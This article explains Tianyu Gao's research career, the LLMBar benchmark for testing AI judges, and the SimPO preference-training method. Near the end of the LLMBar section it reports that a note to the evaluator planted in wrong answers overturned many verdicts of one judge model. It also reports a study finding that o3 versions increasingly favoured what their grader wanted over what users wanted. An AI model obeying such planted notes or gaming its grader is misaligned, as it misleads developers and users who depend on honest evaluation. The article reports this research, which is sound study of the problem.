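# Tianyu Gao's research on testing AI judges, and its link to the SimPO training method

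## Who is Tianyu Gao, and which of this work is Gao's?

Tianyu Gao is a computer scientist who works on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Gao earned a doctorate at Princeton University under Danqi Chen, who co-leads its natural language processing group. Most of Gao's papers are about adapting language models with little data or computing power, or about testing them. Gao co-wrote LLMBar (2023), which tests whether a language model can tell which of two answers follows an instruction. This matters to developers because they now use language models to grade other language models, both to compare finished systems and to produce training data. SimPO (2024), a method for training models on graded pairs of answers, came from the same Princeton group, but Gao did not co-write the paper.

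### Career

Gao started research as an undergraduate at Tsinghua University in Beijing, under Zhiyuan Liu. On a home page from the third year there, Gao described work on relation extraction, the task of finding facts such as "X is the capital of Y" in running text. This work included OpenNRE, an open-source toolkit, and a paper for the AAAI 2019 conference, with Xu Han as equal contributor, on recognising a new kind of relation from a few examples, some of them wrong. Gao's first well-known paper at Princeton was also about learning from a few examples.

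Gao moved to Princeton after completing a bachelor's degree in 2020. The biography for Gao's April 2025 talk at the University of Chicago, *Enabling Language Models to Process Information at Scale*, lists an outstanding paper award at ACL 2022, one of the field's main conferences, and an IBM fellowship in 2023. Gao also led the first workshop on long-context foundation models, at ICML 2024.

Gao's doctoral thesis is titled *Enabling Language Models to Process Information at Scale*. Princeton University's *Tianyu Gao FPO* (2025), the notice of the final public oral, scheduled the defence for 20 November 2025. In the abstract, Gao divides the doctoral work into more efficient ways to pre-train and customise models, text embeddings for search, and the evaluation and improvement of systems that look things up in long texts and cite them. The abstract does not mention AI judges. Gao (2025) gave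 a talk with the same title as the thesis at Stanford on 9 October, six weeks before the scheduled defence, but the seminar page already described Gao as working at OpenAI and having a PhD.

Gao was at OpenAI only briefly. Chen's *Lab* page, which lists current and former members, places Gao at Meta's TBD lab, which works on the company's most advanced models, and also describes Gao as an incoming assistant professor of computer science at the University of California, San Diego. The professorship does not seem to have begun. Gao is not among the six new faculty members in UC San Diego's *New faculty join the Jacobs School* (2025), which covers engineering and computer science for autumn 2025, and Chen's page still described Gao as "incoming" in September 2026.

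### Who wrote LLMBar and SimPO

LLMBar comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023), by Zhiyuan Zeng, Jiatong Yu, Gao, Yu Meng, Tanya Goyal and Chen. *SimPO* (2024) is by Meng, Mengzhou Xia and Chen, who thank Gao, among others, for feedback. Only Meng and Chen co-wrote both papers. The other people named here were all in Chen's group at about the same time as Meng, which is probably why the two works get linked.

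| Person | Place in the group | LLMBar | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhiyuan Zeng | visiting undergraduate, summer 2023 | first author | – |
| Jiatong Yu | undergraduate, 2022–2023 | author | – |
| Tianyu Gao | PhD student until 2025 | author | acknowledgments |
| Yu Meng | visiting PhD student, 2023 | author | first author |
| Tanya Goyal | postdoctoral researcher, 2023–2024 | author | – |
| Mengzhou Xia | PhD student until 2025 | – | author |
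| Danqi Chen | head of the group | last author | last author |

Even LLMBar is somewhat peripheral to Gao's work. Gao's GitHub profile highlights six other projects: SimCSE, LM-BFF, MeZO, DinkyTrain, ALCE and OpenNRE. GitHub allows only six highlights, so LLMBar's absence alone means little, but it fits with the thesis abstract.

### From predicting words to judging answers

Both works rest on a few ideas about how language models produce text and how developers shape it afterwards.

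A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{|y|} P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before the $i$-th. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.05, the whole answer has probability 0.01. Researchers usually work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, here about −4.6. Each additional token lowers the sum or leaves it unchanged, which matters in SimPO.

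Training on raw text makes a model good at continuing text, but a continuation is often a poor reply. In Nathan Lambert's example from the RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, completes a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It gives George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

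The first remedy is instruction tuning. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to give those responses a higher probability. In the Princeton lecture *Instruction Tuning* (2024), Chen and Arora write the quantity to minimise as

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \log P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)$$

which is just the negative of the log probability above.

A worked example of a good answer doesn't show which bad answers to avoid. A preference pair gives some of this information by matching a prompt $x$ with two answers, a winning one $y_w$ and a losing one $y_l$. According to UC Berkeley lecture slides (2026), people wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts for the instruction tuning of InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for ChatGPT. For another 33,000 prompts, the developers sampled four to nine answers each and asked people to rank them. One ranking of nine answers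 yields 36 preference pairs.

The pairs then train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, $R(x, y)$. The standard loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x, y_w) - R(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the winning answer scores 2 points above the losing one, $\sigma$ gives 0.88, which one can read as the predicted chance that a person prefers the winner, and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are the wrong way round by the same margin, the loss is 2.13. Only the difference between scores matters, so a reward of 3 has no meaning on its own.

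Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses this number to train the language model. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm (PPO, in InstructGPT) adjusts the token probabilities so that high-scoring answers become more likely. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. According to UC Berkeley, the gains were uneven. Truthfulness improved, toxicity fell slightly, and bias did not improve. Performance on some ordinary language tasks fell, and the developers had to change the training to recover most of the loss.

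RLHF is one of several ways to learn from preferences. The textbook chapter *Post-training* presents it alongside Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. SimPO is a simpler method related to DPO.

An LLM evaluator, or AI judge, is a language model combined with a prompt to score or compare other models' answers. The prompt usually contains an instruction, two answers and a request to name the better one. Unlike a reward model, which has to learn its scoring from preference pairs, an evaluator can be any capable chatbot with a suitable prompt, and changing the prompt can change its verdicts.

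Evaluators like those LLMBar tests can also replace the people who label pairs. In the lecture *Learning from Preferences* (2024), Chen and Arora list reinforcement learning from AI feedback alongside reinforcement learning from human feedback. An evaluator's mistakes can therefore distort both training and benchmark scores. If a judge favours long or confident answers, the data it labels can train a model to produce them, and a similar judge can then score the model higher on a benchmark for doing so.

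### Prompts: LM-BFF

Gao's first success at Princeton came from work on prompts. In 2020, the normal way to fit a model such as Google's BERT to a task such as sorting film reviews was to attach a small new classifier and train both on labelled examples. GPT-3 had just shown an alternative, in which the user puts a few examples in the prompt and leaves the model's parameters unchanged, but this seemed to require an enormous model. At the end of 2020, Gao, Adam Fisch and Chen released *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, or LM-BFF, which adapted the idea to models hundreds of times smaller.

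Gao explained the method in "Prompting" (2021), an essay for the online magazine *The Gradient*. To classify the review "No reason to watch", the method adds "It was ___" to the end. A model trained on raw text to fill gaps should give "terrible" a higher probability than "great" in the blank. The added text is called the template, and the candidate words are called label words. Prompting adds no new parameters, whereas an ordinary two-way classifier adds 1,024 × 2 to BERT-large. Those parameters start at random values, according to Princeton University teaching slides on LM-BFF, and a few examples are not enough to set them well. Unlike users of GPT-3, Gao and colleagues then trained all of the model's existing parameters on the examples they had.

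But the wording matters a great deal, sometimes in ways a person wouldn't guess. On SST-2, a collection of film reviews, "great/terrible" worked better than "good/bad". "Cat/dog" was worse than either, but better than the sensible words the wrong way round. On SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, moving the blank to the end or swapping the two sentences could lower accuracy by more than 10 points.

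LM-BFF therefore searches for prompts automatically. To find label words, it takes the words that the model rates most likely in the blank for each class, tries combinations of them on the training examples, trains a model with each of the best combinations, and keeps the one that performs best on a small development set. To find templates, it uses T5, a Google model trained to fill in missing stretches of text. T5 receives the examples with their label words and gaps around them, and generates text for the gaps that suits all the examples at once. LM-BFF then chooses among these candidates in a similar way. Most of the results look natural, but a few do not, such as "Hi" as the label word for "follows from".

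Finally, LM-BFF adds demonstrations, which are solved examples placed in the input beside the new case. GPT-3 used random ones. LM-BFF takes one from each class and draws only from the half of the training set most similar to the new input, because a film review should help more with another film review than a restaurant review would.

With RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, and 16 training examples per class, LM-BFF beat standard fine-tuning by 11 points on average and by up to 30 on SNLI. The averages cover five different draws of the training examples because results from so few examples vary widely. The advantage is limited to small training sets, and on SNLI the two methods perform about equally with nearly a thousand examples. Gao acknowledged in The Gradient that the automatic search still needs a hand-made starting point and that the method suits tasks with short inputs and few possible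 answers.

Hardly anyone would now use LM-BFF itself, since large chat models do most such classification from a plain request. For people who do train open models, Princeton NLP's 2026 course slides give LoRA as the default, a technique that freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters. Its four-bit form can fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on one 48-gigabyte graphics card. LM-BFF's use of a template with label words has lasted better. An AI judge that must reply "A" or "B" is, in effect, filling in a template with two label words, and researchers who test such judges also have to check what happens when they swap the two texts.

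### Sentence embeddings: SimCSE

LM-BFF picks similar demonstrations by comparing sentence embeddings. A sentence embedding is a list of numbers, a vector, that a model computes from a sentence, such that sentences with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Search engines also use embeddings to find documents that share a query's meaning but few of its words. LM-BFF used an existing embedding model, SBERT. A few months later, Gao, Xingcheng Yao and Chen published *SimCSE* (2021), a simpler and better way to train an embedding model.

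SimCSE uses contrastive learning, which pulls the vectors of related sentences together and pushes unrelated ones apart. The hard part is getting related sentences without paying people to write them. Deleting or replacing words can reverse a sentence's meaning, so SimCSE puts the unchanged sentence through the model twice. During training, the model uses dropout, which sets a random selection of internal values to zero on every pass, so the two passes yield slightly different vectors. These two vectors are the positive pair, and the other sentences in the same training batch act as negatives.

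For a batch of $N$ sentences, let $h_i$ and $h_i'$ be the two vectors for sentence $i$. The loss for that sentence is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(h_i,\, h_i')/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(h_i,\, h_j')/\tau}}$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and $\tau$, the temperature, sets how heavily near misses count. The fraction is the probability of picking the sentence's own second copy out of the whole batch. The loss is small when the copy stands out clearly. Dropout looks like a technicality here, but the method depends on it: when Gao and colleagues removed it, the representations collapsed.

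A supervised version uses datasets like SNLI. For the sentence "A man is playing a guitar", the positive is a sentence that follows from it ("A man is making music"), and a sentence that contradicts it ("The man is asleep") is an extra negative in the denominator. This negative is harder than a random sentence because it shares the topic and much of the wording.

The standard test compares a model's similarity scores with human ratings of the same sentence pairs, using Spearman's correlation, which measures only how closely the two rankings agree and is scaled here to a maximum of 100. With BERT-base, unsupervised SimCSE reached 76.3 and the supervised version 81.6, gains of 4.2 and 2.2 points over the previous best results. The unsupervised result is more striking because it matched earlier methods that used labelled data. *SimCSE* suggests that the contrastive loss helps by spreading out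 the sentence vectors, which in an untuned language model crowd into a narrow range of directions and make all sentences look similar.

Rating sentence pairs is a different task from searching a million documents, so these scores alone would not show that SimCSE makes a good search engine. Most current embedding models are larger and learn from questions matched with relevant passages, but they still commonly train with a contrastive loss of this form. In the thesis abstract, Gao presents the work as a foundation for search.

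### Public writing

Gao's public writing and talks are technical and don't show what Gao thinks about AI risk or governance. The ten conference presentations on Underline, a site that hosts academic talks, cover subjects such as citations and literature search. *Teach Llamas to Talk*, a 2023 blog post, is about instruction tuning. The essay in The Gradient came out before InstructGPT and does not discuss RLHF.

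It does discuss evaluation at length. One passage covers models that favour an answer before being given any evidence. Zhao and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 the text "N/A" and asked whether the sentiment was positive or negative. An unbiased model should split evenly, but GPT-3 tended towards positive. They measured the bias on such empty inputs and corrected for it.

In another passage, Gao addresses a dispute about whether the impressive results from few examples were real. Perez and colleagues (2021) argued that researchers had overstated the results by choosing prompts and settings with many extra labelled examples, which someone with a truly new task would not have. Gao largely agreed, and LM-BFF had used a development set no bigger than the training set to avoid this problem. But Gao thought researchers could not avoid extra data entirely, because nobody can know that a method works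 without checking it on a decent amount of data somewhere. The compromise was to develop LM-BFF on two tasks, SST-2 and SNLI, and then test it on 13 others.

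## Can a language model tell which answer follows the instruction?

To check whether an AI judge works, researchers need pairs of answers where they already know which one the judge should pick. A collection of such pairs is called a meta-evaluation benchmark. Before LLMBar, researchers mostly built these benchmarks by sampling answers at random and asking crowdworkers which answer in each pair they preferred.

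Zeng, Yu and colleagues argued in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) that many of those verdicts were a matter of taste. Human annotators agreed with each other on 66% of pairs in one benchmark, AlpacaFarm, and 63% in another, MT-Bench, where chance agreement would be 50%. One AlpacaFarm instruction asks for a question with a yes or no answer. The two answers are "Did you have lunch today?" and "Did you attend the meeting?", and the official verdict favours the first. Both follow the instruction, so a judge that matches this verdict hasn't shown that it can recognise a correct answer.

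Each of LLMBar's 419 pairs of answers has one that follows the instruction and one that doesn't. The Natural set contains 100 pairs and the Adversarial set contains 319.

### Building the pairs

The Natural pairs come from AlpacaFarm and LLMEval², a collection of earlier preference data. Zeng and colleagues did a good deal of manual work on them, discarding pairs with no objectively better answer or editing them until there was one. For example, one instruction asked the model to "invert" a sentence about snow-covered trees, which could mean negating it or changing its word order. They rewrote the instruction to ask for a syntactic inversion and supplied a correct answer, "Covered with snow were the trees."

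In the Adversarial set, the wrong answer usually looks better than the right one. It has four parts:

| Subset | Pairs | Source of the wrong answer | Example of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor | 134 | an answer to a similar instruction | a general formula, when the instruction asks for a number |
| GPTInst | 92 | ChatGPT, answering an instruction that GPT-4 has altered | an explanation of "bigger fish to fry" instead of "smaller fish to fry" |
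| GPTOut | 47 | GPT-4, told to write something plausible but unhelpful | "Nickname", as a suggested nickname |
| Manual | 46 | the researchers | background on Catalonia, instead of what happened there on 1 October 2017 |

One Neighbor pair began with an instruction to calculate the surface area of a cube with side length 4. The researchers used sentence embeddings to search the same dataset for the most similar instruction below a similarity limit, which excludes paraphrases, and found "How do you calculate the surface area of a cube?" A weak model, an instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B, answered the original instruction with "144". The other answer was the dataset's reply to the similar instruction, in which a stronger OpenAI model explained the general formula, $6s^2$. This reply is longer and more polished, but it never gives the surface area of the cube in the original instruction.

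Four ChatGPT-based judges then each compared the two answers in both orders, giving eight verdicts per pair. The researchers dropped any pair on which most verdicts were right, but they kept this one. In the final manual check, they noticed that 144 was wrong too and changed it to 96. A judge given the finished item therefore has to choose between "96" alone and a paragraph about cubes.

### The prompts and the 2023 results

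Zeng and colleagues tested GPT-4, ChatGPT, Google's PaLM 2 and two open models, LLaMA-2-70B-Chat and Falcon-180B-Chat. The plain prompt asks for a verdict with no explanation. They tried several additions to it:

- **Rules** tell the judge to put faithful execution of the instruction ahead of helpfulness or detail, to mark down answers that contain more or less than the instruction asks for, and to ignore the order of the answers.
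- **Metrics** have the model first write up to three questions about this particular instruction, such as whether an answer gives exactly three health tips.
- **Reference** has the model first write its own answer, which it then uses for comparison.
- **Chain of thought** asks for a short explanation before the verdict.
- **Swap** asks for an explanation and a verdict in both orders. If the verdicts conflict, the model reads both explanations and decides.
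- **ChatEval**, an earlier method, sets up a discussion between several copies of the model with different roles.

GPT-4 scored as follows. Accuracy is the average over both orders of the answers, and positional agreement is the share of pairs on which GPT-4 picks the same answer in both orders.

| Prompt for GPT-4 | Natural accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Adversarial positional agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
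| Plain | 93.5% | 73.1% | 89.0% |
| Rules | 95.5% | 80.8% | 91.0% |
| Rules, chain of thought | 94.5% | 76.6% | 87.6% |
| Rules, swap | 94.5% | 80.1% | 96.0% |
| Rules, ChatEval | 91.5% | 78.9% | 83.0% |
| Rules, metrics | 93.0% | 82.0% | 88.3% |
| Rules, reference | 95.5% | 82.6% | 88.0% |
| Rules, metrics, reference | 96.0% | 82.8% | 88.2% |

The rules, which take almost no extra work to add, account for 7.7 of the 9.7 points that separate the plain prompt from the best one on Adversarial. For comparison, human experts agreed with each other on 90% of Natural pairs and 95% of Adversarial ones.

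The reference answer matters most when the judge has to work something out. In a side experiment, Zeng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge additions in base 9, where 8 + 1 is written 10. It picked the right sum 21.3% of the time with rules alone and 93.5% of the time with metrics and a reference answer.

The other models did much worse. Switching from the plain prompt to the best GPT-4 prompt raised accuracy on Adversarial from 60.7% to 69.5% for PaLM 2, from 47.6% to 51.3% for Falcon, from 32.6% to 43.4% for LLaMA-2, and from 32.0% to 38.9% for ChatGPT. When Falcon was prompted to explain its verdict, it gave the same verdict in both answer orders on only 12% of LLMBar, so it was mostly choosing by position, which yields about 50% accuracy regardless of the answers' content. ChatGPT's 32% is well below chance, which means it tended to pick the attractive wrong answer.

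Two reward models from AlpacaFarm and a preference model called SteamSHP, all trained on preference data, scored 31% to 38% on Adversarial and only 64% to 70% on Natural. This was perhaps the most worrying result for anyone doing RLHF.

### Explanations and swapped answers

Asking GPT-4 for an explanation lowered its accuracy on the Adversarial set from 80.8% to 76.6%. This was surprising because step-by-step reasoning helps with many other tasks. Zeng and colleagues saw that the explanations were often biased even further towards the more polished answer.

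Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, read 100 such explanations that had ended in a wrong verdict on LLMBar. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the bad answer but chose it anyway. In these cases, the judge gave the flaw too little weight against the answer's appealing qualities.

The swap prompt raised positional agreement more than accuracy, and part of the reason is arithmetic. If a judge contradicts itself on a pair, exactly one of its two verdicts is right, so the pair already counts as half correct:

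$$\text{accuracy} = \text{share right in both orders} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{share contradictory}$$

Resolving a contradiction therefore gains half a pair if the model chooses the right answer and loses half a pair if it chooses the wrong one. Compared with chain of thought alone, swapping raised ChatGPT's agreement on Adversarial from 53.0% to 80.1%, but its accuracy only from 33.2% to 33.3%. ChatGPT resolved its contradictions about as well as random guessing would. GPT-4 did better. Its agreement rose by 8.4 points and its accuracy by 3.5, out of a possible 4.2, but this only returned its accuracy to roughly what it had been with the rules alone.

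### Weak points in the evidence

The human agreement figures come from 80 randomly chosen pairs. Co-authors who hadn't curated the set judged them, with two people judging each pair, and agreed on 18 of 20 Natural pairs and 57 of 60 Adversarial pairs. Because there were only 20 Natural pairs, the true agreement rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

Agreement between two people is also a different measure from accuracy against a fixed answer. Two experts who each independently misjudge 5% of pairs will agree on only about 90% of them. So GPT-4's 96.0% accuracy on Natural doesn't show that it beat the humans, who agreed with each other on 90% of pairs. On Adversarial, it probably trails them by a little more than the 12.2 points between its 82.8% accuracy and their 95% agreement.

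The automatically generated Adversarial pairs include only those that ChatGPT misjudged at least half the time, so its score is biased downward and can't fairly be ranked against the others. LLaMA-2 wasn't used as the filter but did about as badly with the plain prompt, so the weakness isn't unique to ChatGPT.

Another possible source of bias is that GPT-4 wrote the wrong answers in GPTOut, which it later judged. Zeng and colleagues warned that this might give it an unfair advantage. I see little sign of that in the scores, since GPTOut was GPT-4's worst subset with the best prompt, at 72.3%. Judges tend to favour text from models like themselves, so GPT-4 could even have been more likely to choose its own wrong answers. It is hard to tell from 47 pairs.

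More seriously, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) found in *Opening LLM Judges* that always choosing the shorter answer scores 79.9% on Adversarial, almost as high as GPT-4 with rules. One of those rules penalises answers that contain more than the instruction asks for, so some of the gain from the rules may come from favouring shorter answers. A high Adversarial score therefore can't by itself distinguish a careful judge from one that favours short answers.

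Mukherjee and Sitaram also tested 50 open models as judges, which averaged 45.6% on Adversarial. They then trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the right verdict from each judge's internal activations. It reached 84.6%, or 68.6% after they removed the influence of length and other surface features. The judges often contain useful information that their verdicts don't reflect, which fits with the explanations that Jeong and colleagues read.

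LLMBar is small and hand-picked. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that it could be more diverse and that it leaves out conversations longer than a single exchange. It also doesn't separately test factual accuracy or toxicity.

### Comparing answers or scoring them separately

Jeong and colleagues suspected that surface polish sways a judge more when it sees two answers side by side. They had models either compare the answers directly or score each one alone. On Adversarial, separate scoring did better, by 52.4% to 36.1% for GPT-3.5, 82.8% to 77.7% for GPT-4, and 87.8% to 85.9% for GPT-4o. On MT-Bench, which has ordinary answers, direct comparison did better, by 69.4% to 52.3% for GPT-4o.

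The MT-Bench result may partly reflect the scoring method, because MT-Bench allows ties, and a judge that scores answers separately can record a tie only by giving both the same score. Zeng and colleagues had also found almost no difference for GPT-4 on Adversarial (82.4% with separate ratings, 82.8% with comparison). The bias looks real for weaker judges but small for strong ones.

Jeong and colleagues' remedy, PrePair, has the judge analyse each answer separately, then compare the answers using both analyses. It raised GPT-3.5's score from 36.1% to 54.2%, but GPT-4o's only from 85.9% to 86.2%.

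### Which findings held

In *ReIFE*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025) retested LLMBar's prompts on a much larger scale, with 25 open models, 15 evaluation methods and four datasets. Adding metrics and a reference answer to a baseline that already included rules still raised average Adversarial accuracy, from 53.5% to 58.3%. Swapping again made judges more consistent. Chain of thought made no difference on Adversarial and slightly lowered the average over all four datasets, so the evidence that it doesn't help is stronger than the evidence that it hurts. PrePair had the best overall average, but only by 1.7 points, and it did worse than the baseline on long summarisation tasks.

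The choice of model mattered far more than the prompt. Liu and colleagues found that the ranking of models barely changed across methods, while the best method depended on the model. Elaborate prompts often didn't help, and debates between several roles did worse on average than asking for a verdict directly. As a judge, GPT-4o scored 84.5% on Adversarial with LLMBar's short prompt with rules, 78.8% with the prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark, and 70.2% with AlpacaEval's.

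They also found that judges rank differently on Adversarial than on the other three datasets, whose rankings largely agree. This supports Zeng and colleagues' claim that LLMBar measures something the older tests don't, and it is also a reason not to choose a judge on LLMBar alone.

The finding about explanations has held up least well. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, asked judges whether one answer meets one specific requirement. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 82.2% when it gave reasons before its verdict. Reasoning may help here because there is no rival answer to mislead the judge. But reasoning now seems to help on LLMBar as well. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on all 419 pairs. Its accuracy rose from 67.3% to 84.7% when it was allowed to think at length, although the thinking version saw each pair in only one order.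 Training models to reason for thousands of tokens is rather different from asking them for a brief explanation, as was done in 2023.

Reward models have improved too. Lambert and colleagues ran many more of them on LLMBar for RewardBench, a 2024 benchmark for reward models. In *IF-RewardBench* (2026), Wen, Niu and colleagues reported that Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, scored 88.1% on Adversarial. Not all small judges score this high. In *VERA* (2026), a new training method brought an 8-billion-parameter judge to 65.0% and a 14-billion-parameter one to 70.2%.

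### Harder tests and the latest scores

Wen and colleagues consider LLMBar close to saturation. In their tests, Gemini 3 Flash scored 88.7% on its Adversarial set, DeepSeek-V3.2 88.1% and GPT-5 mini 85.3%. Their own benchmark has 842 instructions, some with system prompts or earlier conversation, and judges rank about seven answers to each. One answer counts as better only if it meets every requirement that the other meets and at least one more. All the answers to an instruction come from the same model, which limits differences in style. The better answer is the longer one 49% of the time, so choosing by length works about as well as guessing.

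Each judge's score is the Kendall correlation between its ranking of the answers and the correct ranking, so a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores around 0. Given a checklist of requirements, the best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.609 and humans scored 0.755. Without the checklist, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.513, DeepSeek-V3.2 0.288 and Skywork-Reward-V2 0.133, although the three had been within a point of each other on LLMBar. Most judges ranked answers worse than chance when the user's request conflicted with the system prompt, which should take priority.

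*RubricEval* has 3,486 judgments, each about a single requirement. Its answers are ordinary model outputs, whereas LLMBar's wrong answers are mostly contrived. GPT-4o, a common choice of judge, scored 84.4% on the easy part and 56.0% on the hard part, where chance is 50%. OpenAI's o3 scored 84.8% on the hard part, but I would discount that figure because o3 was partly scored against its own judgments. Pan and colleagues used o3 and DeepSeek-R1 to decide the correct labels for the hard cases and kept only the cases on which the two agreed. When people checked 160 labels from the whole benchmark, they agreed with 85% of them.

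The newest LLMBar scores, from Subramanian in November 2026, cover all 419 pairs in both orders. Claude Opus 5.5 with thinking got 91.4%, GPT-5.6 got 89.6% with reasoning and 87.8% without, and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 got 74.2%. Pooling the 2023 results the same way gives GPT-4 about 87% with its best prompt. The top score has therefore risen only about four points in three years, though the prompts differ. Some of the remaining errors may be on pairs with a disputable answer, since the experts disagreed on 6% of the pairs they checked.

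A judge can also score well on LLMBar and still be easy to manipulate. Subramanian tested models that return a verdict without writing any text. Two of these, Mercury-Decide and DReX-Max, scored 88.5% and 88.3% on LLMBar. Subramanian also tested them with a note to the evaluator added to the wrong answers in LLMBar and another benchmark. The note overturned 49% of Mercury-Decide's correct verdicts and none of DReX-Max's.

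Such errors matter in training because a model can learn to please its judge instead of its users. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues found that successive versions of o3 from a single reinforcement learning run increasingly favored what they believed their grader wanted over what users or developers wanted.

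## How does SimPO train a model on preferences, and how good is the evidence for it?

SimPO simplifies Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO removed the separate reward model used in RLHF, and SimPO also removes the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training.

### DPO's loss

RLHF usually subtracts a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the reference model. Without it, a model that chases reward can drift into strange text that happens to score well. On paper, this problem has an exact solution: the best model multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

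$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $P$ is the model in training, $P_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model and $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the reward-model loss, which depends only on the difference between two rewards. This leaves the DPO loss:

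$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{P(y_w \mid x)}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{P(y_l \mid x)}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

An answer's reward is now a measure of how much likelier it has become since training began.

### SimPO's two changes

A trained model writes answers using only its own probabilities, not the reference model's. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) argued in *SimPO* that DPO therefore trains the wrong quantity. In almost half of the training pairs that their DPO model ranked correctly by DPO's reward, the model gave the losing answer a higher average log probability per token.

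Their first change is to use that average, times $\beta$, as the reward. A plain sum would not do, because each extra token lowers it, and a model would have to inflate the probabilities of long winning answers to rank them first. The second change is a target margin $\gamma$ by which the winner's reward should exceed the loser's. The loss becomes

$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log P(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log P(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

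SimPO's reward only approximately matches how models generate text. Average log probability is a common way to rank candidates in beam search, which keeps several partial answers and extends the best. But in their own tests, Meng and colleagues either sampled each token at random or took the most likely one.

A made-up pair shows how the two losses can disagree:

| Answer | Tokens | Log probability | Same, reference model | Average per token |
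|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 10 | −12 | −16 | −1.2 |
| Loser | 30 | −30 | −31 | −1.0 |

The winner's log probability has risen by 4 since training began, and the loser's by 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's rewards are 0.4 and 0.1. The difference of 0.3 has the right sign and gives a loss of about 0.55, even though the loser is still more likely per token. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, SimPO's rewards are −2.4 and −2.0, a difference of −0.4. Subtracting the margin $\gamma$ gives −1.4 and a loss of about 1.62, so SimPO corrects this pair much more strongly.

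SimPO also divides each answer's weight in the training update by the answer's length. DPO gives every token the same weight, so a 30-token answer can dominate a 10-token one.

To reach the margin, the winner's average log probability has to exceed the loser's by $\gamma/\beta$, which is 0.5 here. The winner's could rise from −1.2 to −0.5, or the loser's could fall from −1.0 to −1.7, and the loss would be the same. So training can reduce the loss without making good answers more likely. Meng and colleagues found that larger margins tended to lower the average log probability of winning answers. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports a similar result from training a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with a length-normalized version of DPO plus a supervised term. The per-token probability of losing answers fell by a factor of about a million, while that of winning answers stayed near its starting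 point.

### The 2024 experiments

Meng and colleagues trained two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, under two settings each. In the Base setting, they instruction-tuned the raw model themselves, then trained it on the existing preference pairs in UltraFeedback, a public dataset. In the Instruct setting, they started from the developer's finished chat model and had it write five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt. A small reward model, PairRM, scored the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the preference pair.

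The main tests were AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo judges whether the model's answer is better than GPT-4 Turbo's own. Its length-controlled win rate is the share of wins after a statistical correction for answer length. Arena-Hard has 500 mostly technical questions, and GPT-4 Turbo judges the model's answers against those of an older GPT-4.

| Setting | AlpacaEval 2 before | DPO | SimPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, SimPO |
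|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 8.4% | 15.1% | 21.5% | 10.4% | 16.6% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 17.1% | 26.8% | 32.1% | 16.3% | 21.0% |
| Llama-3-Base | 6.2% | 18.2% | 22.0% | 15.9% | 23.4% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 26.0% | 40.3% | 44.7% | 32.6% | 33.8% |

The AlpacaEval 2 columns are length-controlled. SimPO beat DPO in every setting on both benchmarks, and on AlpacaEval 2 it also beat seven other methods. Its lead over DPO on Arena-Hard in the Llama-3-Instruct setting is too small to be conclusive, since the 95% confidence intervals overlap by more than half their width (30.3% to 34.8% for DPO, 32.0% to 35.9% for SimPO). On a third benchmark, MT-Bench, the methods were hardly distinguishable.

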